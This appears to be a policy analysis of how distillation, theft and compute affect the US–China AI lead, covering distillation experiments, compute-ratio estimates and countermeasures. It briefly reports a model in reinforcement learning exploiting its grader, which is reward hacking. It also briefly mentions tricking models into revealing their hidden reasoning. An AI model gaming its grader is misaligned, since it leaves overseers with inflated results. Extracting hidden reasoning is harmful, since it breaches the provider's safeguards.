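In her April 2026 testimony to the Senate, Toner distinguished the finished model from its three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. Distillation mainly leaks data, whereas someone who steals a frontier model's weights, a file of several terabytes, can run the model, modify it and build on it.

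| Component of the lead | Do outputs reveal it? | How a rival can get it | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer style | Yes | Training on ordinary conversations | Days or weeks |
| Worked solutions | Yes | Training on questions with full solutions | Weeks to a few months |
| Patterns of tool use | Yes, for short tasks | Training on records of commands and their results | Weeks to a few months |
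| Judgements of quality | Yes | Asking the model to grade attempts | Almost none |
| Knowledge that something can be done | Yes | Watching the model do it | None to learn it, months to reproduce it |
| Reasoning that the provider hides or summarises | Partly | Training on summaries and written explanations | Months, with losses |
| Skill on long tasks | Partly | Practice with the stronger model's advice | Months, with much of the gap remaining |
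| Unpublished algorithms and training software | No | Reinvention, hiring or theft | Unpredictable |
| Staff know-how | No | Hiring or long experience | Often years |
| Chips and energy | No | Buying, renting, smuggling or building | Often years |
| Customer data and revenue | No | Winning customers | Often years |
| Unreleased models | No | Theft, or waiting for a release | At least until release |

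The delays are estimates, because only a few cases have known dates. MiniMax began collecting outputs from a new Claude model within a day of its release. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University team was training on its answers by November, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A large developer may also have to wait for its next training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) supposes that this might take three months. Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months, but that average covers both skills that leak in weeks and advantages that don't leak at all.

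### What the student never sees

DeepSeek's own work shows that a model's answers reveal little about how it was trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each maths or programming question, a program checked them, and training made the more successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. It also wrote software to move work efficiently between its chips, and it gave up on several ideas. When it tried small base models, they began to repeat themselves. Using a second model to grade each step of the reasoning also worked poorly, because the model in training learned to exploit the grader.

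DeepSeek later trained smaller models on 800,000 samples it had generated with R1. Those samples contain R1's solutions, but not the checking program, the rewards, the chip software or the abandoned ideas. A company with only these samples could train a model to imitate R1 well without knowing how to make R1's successor. Other developers know R1's training method because DeepSeek published it, whereas American companies have become less willing to publish their research.

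The samples also cover only the questions that somebody asked. How well the student generalizes to other questions depends on its base model, the pretrained model that the copying starts from.

### Copying style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 percent of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

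The raters were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used one 13 percent of the time, and the trained model 81 percent. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83 percent of the time. The trained models also became more cautious, like ChatGPT, and produced less toxic text. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

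Narrow copying worked much better. Starting from ten sample questions, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 more of the same kind, with answers. After training on these, the same base model scored 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of further training mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. Training it to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. They advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

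The 2023 "false promise" experiment is a poor guide to what a large Chinese company can do now. Lambert's lower estimate for the February 2026 campaigns, 150 billion tokens, is a thousand times the experiment's largest dataset. The researchers also didn't try using ChatGPT as a grader. They expected copying to work well when both groups had equally good base models, because the copier could avoid paying people to write training examples. Moonshot and Alibaba fit that description better than a university team with a 13-billion-weight model does.

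### Worked solutions and trial and error

In 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy only on 800,000 samples from its R1 model, and the other only by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test (percent correct) | R1, the teacher | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone |
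|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The distilled student came within ten points of R1 on every test, though R1 has about 21 times as many weights. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond the best existing abilities might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which a company copying someone else's model doesn't pay.

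Distillation helps most when a developer hasn't yet mastered the harder method, reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) averages the scores from DeepSeek's four tests and gets 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning. It also cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, where the scores were closer, at 60.71 and 58.91. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a later model, trained by reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-weight base, beat DeepSeek's distilled model at mathematical reasoning. So the large gap in DeepSeek's results partly reflects how well it could do reinforcement learning on a small model at the time.

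The student's size matters too, especially for difficult problems. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and found that shrinking the student from 32 billion weights to 1.5 billion lowered its score on MATH from 94.3 to 83.9 percent and on the harder AIME from 72.6 to 28.9 percent.

More data may not make up for a weak base model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a branching procedure that called a language model between 3 and 85 times on each problem. Extra calls nearly always improved the teacher's answers, but the performance of the student trained on them showed no clear trend, so a student doesn't automatically get the full benefit of the computation behind its training data. A student with 1.7 billion weights stayed below the teacher whatever the mix of data or the length of training, while one with 4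 billion weights overtook it.

### Epoch's estimate of the saving

Epoch estimated how much computation copying saves by calculating how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to match the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models. Distillation reduced the pretraining needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH and several-fold on GPQA Diamond.

Such large savings on single tests may not hold for a model's general abilities, so Epoch also looked at models that do well on many tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation in that case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, lost to the full model in only about 56 percent of comparisons judged by people,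 but it is worse at recalling facts.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can make computation go several times further across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times. It can save far more on a narrow skill. The estimate combines two different things, savings in data and savings in model size, and Epoch calls the evidence "shoddy", but the direction agrees with the experiments. Copying works best on the skills a developer chooses to ask about, which may help to explain why *How far behind are open models?* finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

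### Reasoning that providers hide

DeepSeek could train its student models on R1's complete reasoning. American companies generally show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or just the answer and any explanation the model includes with it. CNAS warns that users can sometimes trick a model into revealing the hidden reasoning.

Removing the reasoning from a model's solutions can ruin them as training data. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion weights that scored 68.4 percent on MATH-500 before any copying. After training on complete solutions from a model twice its size, it scored 67.8 percent, so it had learned nothing useful about maths. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning lowered its score to 31.4 percent, because it learned to give answers without working them out.

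But training on a model's written explanations can improve a weaker model a lot, even if those explanations aren't the model's private reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 3.4 percent after training on bare answers and between 52 and 55 percent after training on solutions with working. Training on summaries helped less than training on full working, but it still helped.

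On MATH, which is harder, students trained on bare answers scored 11 percent, and those trained on worked solutions scored between 12 and 16 percent. Hiding the reasoning may protect difficult skills better than easy ones, because a short explanation of a hard problem leaves out more of the steps the student needs. A 3-billion-parameter model could also fail because it is too weak, and a frontier-sized student might fill in the missing steps itself. These results show that hiding reasoning slows copying by small models, but not how much it slows Moonshot.

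### Grading and long tasks

A rival can work around hidden reasoning by letting the student model do its own reasoning and using the stronger model to judge the result. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested such a method, turning GPT-5.2's text into marking criteria for a student with 4 billion weights. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 24 to 65 percent, but it gained less than two points on tests of science, health advice and following instructions.

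The student was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, so part of the rise on AIME may have come from the training bringing back skills Alibaba had already given it, rather than from GPT-5.2. But for a company trying to catch up, it hardly matters whether a stronger model's judgement adds a skill or brings out an existing one.

Long tasks are harder to copy because errors accumulate. A student model that makes the right move 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a wrong one will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. An expert's record may not help after the first mistake, because it doesn't show how to recover from a mistake the expert never made.

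Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, tried to solve this by letting the student ask for help. Their student, a model with 4 billion weights, worked through long tasks by typing commands and could question DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at any time. The adviser replied in text but ran no commands. When the student succeeded with advice, the researchers used the record of that attempt to judge the student's later, unaided attempts at the same task. They then tested the student on 640 tasks without the adviser.

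| Type of task | Student before training | Reinforcement learning, no adviser | Trained with the adviser | The adviser itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 77.3 | 85.2 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| Coding | 27.3 | 32.0 | 36.7 | 78.1 |
| Automated research | 46.1 | 38.3 | 55.5 | 83.6 |
| General | 39.8 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 91.4 |
| Visual design | 36.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Average | 45.3 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 80.7 |

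On average, the student closed 41 percent of the gap to its adviser. Reinforcement learning alone closed 25 percent, so the adviser accounted for less than half of the progress. In coding, the student was still more than 40 points behind. Imitating the successful records word for word worked less well, averaging 55.4.

The content of the advice did matter. The average fell from 59.8 to 56.9 when Luo and colleagues deleted the adviser's replies from the records, and to 54.6 when they substituted replies about a different task. The trained student also improved by about five points on each of two outside programming tests. But the largest student in the study had 9 billion weights, and it gained only half as much as the smaller one. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a student the size of Kimi K3, which would start with much stronger skills.

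### Knowing that something can be done

A rival can learn from a leading model without training on its outputs. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners knew was possible once someone had run it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less computation.

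This kind of leak can happen without a product. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, but every rival learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model could be that good at hacking, and blocking accounts can't undo that.

A developer that knows a method exists must still find out how it works. Epoch points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so American successes haven't removed their need to experiment. American developers can also learn from Chinese ones, who publish many of their own methods. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes new methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the computation and memory a model needs. Zhipu has already adopted DeepSeek's.

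### What stays behind, and how it can leak anyway

Chips, power stations and money don't pass through an API. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A company that copies a model also doesn't get the model's customers, or the record of what those customers ask for and where the model fails. Even the developer can't see some of that record, because Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their requests with the companies whose models it sells.

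Unpublished algorithms don't appear in outputs, but they are still hard to protect. Toner explains that such a secret may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers still know these secrets when they change jobs. A sentence from the right internal message might save a rival more time than a million answers from a model. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

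Toner wants the government to treat distillation as one of several leaks because she thinks other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, have mattered at least as much to Chinese progress. Chan makes a similar judgement. CNAS gives distillation more weight, partly because China has few companies that supply expert-written examples and practice tasks for AI training. Chinese developers may be using Claude to get this material, which American developers buy from contractors.

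These views are compatible, because American outputs can be an important source of data without being the main cause of Chinese progress. The experiments partly support Toner, because the same data produced very different results in different base models. But the experiments can't rank the causes of Chinese progress, so her claim about the other factors remains an expert's judgement.

Unless someone steals the weights, unreleased models are the best protected part of the lead, because outsiders have no outputs to collect. But to earn money from its best work, a developer eventually has to sell something close to it, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5.

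### A leading model as a research assistant

Suppose an engineer in Beijing asks an American model why a training run keeps crashing. The model finds the bug and the engineer fixes it. The engineer's company has gained a week without distilling the model, since it never trains on the reply.

The study with the adviser came from researchers at Peking University, the Chinese retailer JD.com and several other institutions. They disclosed that they used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a DeepSeek model to write code for their experiments and to polish the paper, and they reviewed the results themselves. Many scientists now work this way. In this case, an American model helped Chinese researchers study how to learn from stronger models. A large AI company could do the same with thousands of assistants running all day.

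Of the parts of a lead that outputs don't reveal directly, training software comes closest to leaking. An assistant can't show a rival Anthropic's private code, but it may be able to write code that does the same job, so the rival wouldn't need the original. For example, it might adapt a training program to run on Huawei's chips.

Unpublished algorithms and staff know-how leak only partly through an AI's outputs. A good assistant can suggest methods from the published literature, spot a badly designed experiment, and help a rival reinvent an idea that an American company has kept secret. It normally can't describe what happened in that company's failed training runs, because those records aren't in its training data. The rival has to discover the same failures through its own experiments, which require chips.

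Chips also limit how much an assistant can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes twelve months, half spent writing and fixing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. An assistant that makes the coding four times as fast cuts the project to seven and a half months. Even an assistant that wrote all the code instantly would leave six months of experiments. Better choices of experiment could reduce that, but an assistant can't supply the chips to run them. Outputs don't transfer customer data, revenue or energy either, though faster research may help a company earn more.

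American developers have the same assistants and usually get them earlier. Toner notes that these developers increasingly automate their own work, sometimes with models they haven't released. Epoch expects the companies with the most computation to benefit most, since they can run more copies of the best models, and thinks this could widen the capability gap.

If both sides sped up equally, though, the lead would shrink in months. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months of work behind, and assistants make research 1.6 times as fast in both countries, as in the twelve-month project. The Chinese developer would then need only five months to reach the American developer's current level, although the capability gap between them would be unchanged. To keep an eight-month lead, the American developer would have to widen that gap.

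Unlike copied answers, assistance stops when access stops, which favours the provider. Luo and colleagues tested a version of their student that could consult the adviser but hadn't trained on the records of its advice. It scored 62.4 with the adviser available and 47.5 without. A Chinese company that lost access to American models would keep the code those models had written, but its engineers would have to switch to the best Chinese assistant, which may already be good enough for much of the work. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped in its own training, so losing access would set such a company back only by the difference between an American assistant and its own.

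## Whether computing power is a lead that outputs cannot carry away

A rival that copied every skill of the best American model would still need chips to run the copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications that use those models. Distillation narrows the gap in models but doesn't give the rival any chips, so some analysts think America's lasting advantage is its capacity to run AI on a large scale. On this view, a country that could run nine or ten times as much AI as another would be far more powerful, even if their models were equally good.

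In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a compute policy specialist, expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this would matter less than people feared. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one factory can build a flagship product as good as its competitor's, but a competitor with ten factories can build far more and spread its fixed costs over more units. Similarly, China could gather enough chips to train an excellent model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. But it would struggle to serve as many users, try as many research ideas or support as many leading companies as the United States.

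Heim pictured AI systems as "virtual employees", of which an economy can employ only as many as its chips can run. With roughly ten times as much compute, he wrote, the United States could field proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. His forecast about models was wrong, because Chinese models were still months behind at the end of 2025. But that forecast doesn't affect his main argument, which concerns what the United States would keep if the models were equal.

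### Forethought's argument

The research group Forethought published a more detailed version in October 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow its frontier research while continuing to deploy AI, because it is several years ahead in compute but only a few months ahead in research. Parrack calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets.

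Compute speeds up research because a company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. The gain is less than proportional because some research has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. If speed rises as a power of compute, the exponent is about 0.51 (3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9), so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

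The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its own compute. With 57 percent, it would have twice its rival's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety and security.

Compute also determines how many AI workers a country can run. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many in its economy and armed forces. Parrack says this would be enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker, and treats nine as something of a minimum. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, and each spent half a unit on research, they would have 0.5 and 8.5 units left for other work, a ratio of 17 to 1. That assumes a single American research effort. If three American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

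Leakage affects a lead in research speed more than a lead in AI labour. Faster research produces better models, and rivals can learn from those models as soon as they go on sale. But AI workers produce drug candidates, repaired software and engineering designs, most of which a rival can't obtain by querying the model.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't. Pooling would help, because many separate users now share the chips on each side. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites this division to explain why it expects China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of the compute. But China would have to take chips away from every other use, and at 9 to 1, an American company with more than 11 percent of its country's compute would still have more than all of China. At 5 to 1 the company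 would need more than 20 percent, so the objection is stronger if the lower estimates of the ratio are right.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down, so a change of policy in Washington could erode the American lead in computing power even though distillation cannot. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if no American chips reached China. With unrestricted sales of NVIDIA's H200, it would get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. Chips already installed would slow the fall in the overall ratio, but not for long. If the American stock doubled from 9 units to 18 in a year and China received new chips at the lowest of these ratios, 1.2, China's stock would grow from 1 unit to 8.5. The overall ratio would drop from 9 to about 2.

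The last danger is that the United States accidentally slows too much and China pulls ahead. The best answer to this is the research capacity that a country keeps in reserve when it paces itself. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, an American company would make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But it would first have to notice the deficit, which is harder now that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. The figure of 1.9 also assumes that both sides have equally good AI, so the company would recover more slowly if its AI were worse at research than its rival's. If AI were improving explosively, even three months might be too long.

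### What the estimates count

Published ratios range from about 5:1 to more than 100:1. Some cover all the chips in use, and others cover only one year's production. Only some include chips that Chinese companies rent.

The Federal Reserve (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. These figures cover only the AI supercomputers that researchers had identified by July 2025, which held an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. Just Security repeats the percentages without this caveat. The true ratio could be higher or lower, depending on which country's machines are easier to find.

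A chart in Heim's article gives the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent. That is a ratio of 6.4 to 1, well short of the "roughly 10 times" in his text. The writer Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Anthropic cites a study that found a ratio of about 11, but this is the advantage the United States would have if it tightened restrictions on Chinese access to American compute.

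The comparison of Huawei with NVIDIA gives a much larger number because it covers only new chips from two companies. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei produced 5 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2025, and will produce 4 percent as much in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. That was generous, since Chan (2026) reports a plan for 750,000 of Huawei's latest chips this year. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calculates that 750,000 chips would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce.

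But comparing Huawei with NVIDIA leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Huawei accounted for only about half of Chinese companies' AI chip sales in China in 2025, according to Chan, and another Chinese maker, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. In America, Google and Amazon also make their own chips. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that compares 6.89 million new chips from all American makers, measured in units of NVIDIA's B300, with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei.

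Chinese companies also use chips they don't own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026, but that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's total by more than 60 percent. For example, if the United States owns 100 units of compute and China owns 5, renting 3 of the American units would reduce the US advantage from 20 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

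| Source | US to China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 5.3 to 1 | Known AI supercomputers, July 2025 |
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 | Total compute in its chart, 2025 |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | Compute capacity, November 2026 |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | National AI compute, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 11 to 1 | Compute each side could use under tighter US restrictions |
| King | 20 to 1 or more | Chips each country owns, 2026 |
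| Council on Foreign Relations | 25 to 1 | New chips in 2026, NVIDIA against Huawei |
| Hudson Institute | 43 to 1, up to 111 to 1 | New chips in 2026, all American makers against Huawei |

The number of AI workers each country can run today depends on all the chips it can use, including old, smuggled and rented ones. The estimates between 5 and 12 are therefore more suitable for comparing countries today, and Parrack's 9 is a reasonable choice. The production figures are a better guide to the future, because new chips will soon make up most of each country's stock. They suggest that the ratio will rise if China has to rely on its own factories.

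### From chips to AI workers

A country's number of AI workers depends on three quantities. Let *C* be its total compute, *f* the share available for the work in question, and *k* the compute that one worker uses. It can then run

*N* = *C* × *f* / *k*

workers at once. Take 900,000 American chips and 100,000 Chinese ones of the same type, and let each chip run ten AI workers. If the models are equally good and both countries use every chip for this work, the United States has 9 million workers and China has 1 million.

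If the Chinese model needs half as much compute for each task, *k* is half as large and China can run 2 million workers on the same chips. The ratio then falls to 4.5 to 1.

Much of a country's compute may go to consumer uses such as chatbots, homework help and holiday planning. If each side uses half its chips this way, both workforces shrink by half and the ratio stays at 9. The ratio drops to 4.5 only if the United States alone uses half its chips for consumers, which could happen if American companies served customers all over the world while Beijing reserved its chips for industry and the army.

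| Case | American AI workers | Chinese AI workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, all chips available | 9 million | 1 million | 9 |
| Chinese model needs half the compute | 9 million | 2 million | 4.5 |
| Half of each country's chips serve consumers | 4.5 million | 0.5 million | 9 |
| Half of the American chips alone serve consumers | 4.5 million | 1 million | 4.5 |
| As above, and the Chinese model needs half the compute | 4.5 million | 2 million | 2.25 |
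| Each country uses 50,000 chips for consumers | 8.5 million | 0.5 million | 17 |

In the last case, consumer demand is the same in both countries, and meeting it takes half of China's chips but only a small share of America's. Parrack's 17 to 1 ratio comes from the same arithmetic, which puts the smaller side at a disadvantage whenever both have to set aside the same fixed amount.

Ordinary chat may need fairly little computing power, however. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many as OpenAI reported having. An agent that works on a task for hours uses much more compute than a chatbot answering short questions, so a company with enough chips to run a national chatbot may still have too few to supply the country with agents that work as engineers.

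AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its plan with a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for research to make models more capable and 19 percent for serving customers. After pacing, these shares become 19 and 51 percent, so the company would have about 2.7 times as much compute for customers without buying more chips. These figures are invented, but they show why a slowdown in research needn't weaken a country that gets its strength from deployment, since the chips taken from research can run more AI workers.

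### Uses that need many copies and uses that need one

Large numbers of AI workers are useful when a job can be split into many parts. In research, thousands of copies of an AI can try different ideas at once, though Parrack's estimate implies that nine times the compute would make a single research programme only about three times as fast. Research that depends on physical experiments gains less. A country with nine times as many AI chemists could propose nine times as many drugs, but it would still have to test them on patients.

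Economic output also rises less than proportionally with the number of workers. Companies will give the first AI workers the most valuable jobs, and the supply of factories, laboratories and customers won't grow ninefold to keep the rest busy. If Ding is right that economies take decades to absorb a new technology, much of the extra labour might have nothing useful to do for years. A large American surplus would then be worth less at first than its size suggests, but more as companies learned to use it.

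Drones are a less obvious case. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are already buying systems that use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An army with more swarms needs more copies of the model, but a thousand swarms with ten copies each would use only 1 percent of China's million AI workers in the example. Drones that lose radio contact would have to rely on onboard chips, which estimates of data-centre compute leave out. The number of drones is likely to limit an army more than the number of AI workers, and China has the advantage in drone numbers. Chan thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match Chinese ones in physical production.

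Some attacks need only one copy of a capable model. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, 22 attempts would give an attacker about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a small criminal group could afford that many. Similarly, someone designing a pathogen would need only one good design, so running the model a million times would add little. Materials and laboratory skill would limit such an attacker more than compute.

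Parrack's ratio of several AI defenders to each attacker is too simple a comparison, because attackers can choose where to concentrate. If 9 million defenders were spread evenly over a million organisations, each organisation would have nine, but one million attackers could send a thousand against each of a thousand targets. Defenders have a different advantage, since one repair to a common program protects everyone who installs it, and a country with more compute can search more code for flaws. But Project Glasswing has already found flaws much faster than maintainers fix them, so more AI workers would help most if they could also test and install repairs.

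The compute lead is therefore more useful to a coalition that wants to outproduce China over many years than to a government trying to prevent a single catastrophic attack. Preventing an attack depends much more on who has a dangerous model at all, which leaked outputs can change.

### Whether efficient models close the gap

Chinese developers have worked hard to get more out of each chip. Chan describes their use of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. Alibaba has pushed its Qwen models towards 4 bits per weight, and Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run at that precision. But too little precision makes a model worse, and American companies are pursuing the same savings. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so an American rival can often adopt them and restore the original ratio. To cancel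 a 9 to 1 disadvantage through efficiency alone, China would need models that did the same work with a ninth of the compute, and would have to keep American companies from matching that efficiency.

Leakage can reduce the number of chips a rival needs for a particular job, even though it can't give the rival more chips. DeepSeek's distilled models showed that a small model trained on a large model's outputs can do a narrow job almost as well as the large one. American companies can distil their own models too, with full access to the reasoning they hide from customers. So copying lowers the cost of running Chinese AI without giving it a cost advantage over American AI.

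Unlike the cheap Chinese models of 2025, Kimi K3 suggests that a lead in computing power still matters. Anyone may download it, but Chris McGuire notes in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that it is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop computer. Even at 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. It needs advanced data-centre chips, and American companies design almost all of these. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. That price may include a profit or reflect Moonshot's own shortage of chips, so it isn't an exact measure of running costs. Still, McGuire argues that if Chinese companies need models this large to stay near the frontier, American compute becomes more important to them.

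Most of the chips that can run K3 are outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen.

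Such a system comes from China, but an American employer runs it on a chip the employer has access to, so it counts as American labour. China gains influence over the software that other countries depend on, which matters in the contest for customers, but it gains no AI workers.

### Rented chips, electricity and adoption

Renting is the quickest way for China to add compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million NVIDIA H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Heim described a leak of similar size in 2024, when TSMC unknowingly made about 3 million chip components for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, with the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s. Both figures are large for China, but 1 million H100s is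 less than 15 percent of what the Institute for Progress expects American companies to produce in 2026, even if each B300 is counted as only one H100.

The forecast for 2027 already looks doubtful. In November, NVIDIA began to require cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The black-market price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million. Washington's new rules on rented chips followed within days. By 25 November, rental prices for B300s had fallen and Asian data centres were looking for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Falling rents and rising black-market prices are what we would expect if Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and trying to buy their own. But a few weeks of prices are weak evidence,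 and earlier restrictions also worked until companies found a way around them.

China's own factories could add more over time. Chan reports that Chinese chipmakers aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one or two years. If Huawei's output rose fivefold from the Institute for Progress estimate and American production stood still, the ratio for new chips would still be between 9 and 22 to 1. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) similarly found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in several respects but still faced major bottlenecks.

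China's strongest input is electricity. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2026) that China's reserve margin, its spare generating capacity relative to demand, has never dropped below 80 percent. This lets China use less efficient chips in larger numbers. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with more energy and engineering work. But China can use its spare power only if it has enough chips, so electricity could narrow the gap mainly by holding back the United States, if American companies bought chips faster than they could connect them. If a third of its chips were waiting for power, the American advantage would fall from 9 to 6.

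China could also offset its disadvantage in computing power by adopting AI faster. Beijing's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare and government, and China has set up a $138 billion national venture capital fund that has robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target. But to fully offset a ninefold disadvantage, China would have to put nine times as large a share of its AI capacity to productive use. Even a smaller advantage in adoption is uncertain, given Ding's evidence that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt cloud computing.

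None of these changes alone would close a 9 to 1 gap, but their effects multiply. If the Chinese model needed half the compute, a third of American chips stood idle, and China used its AI one and a half times as effectively, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1. The United States would still have more AI labour in use, but China could match it in any field by devoting twice as large a share of its AI labour to that field as the United States did.

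## Whether leakage can be slowed enough to matter

In 2026, American companies and the US government made their first serious attempt to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. By late November, people familiar with two of those developers had told Reuters that the attempt had slowed the developers down. These accounts are the first evidence that countermeasures can reduce leakage, but nobody yet knows whether the American lead has grown as a result.

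### The measures of 2026

| Date | Measure | What it does | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year | Companies' own safeguards | Check who customers are, look for signs of copying, and block or hinder suspected copiers | Terms of service |
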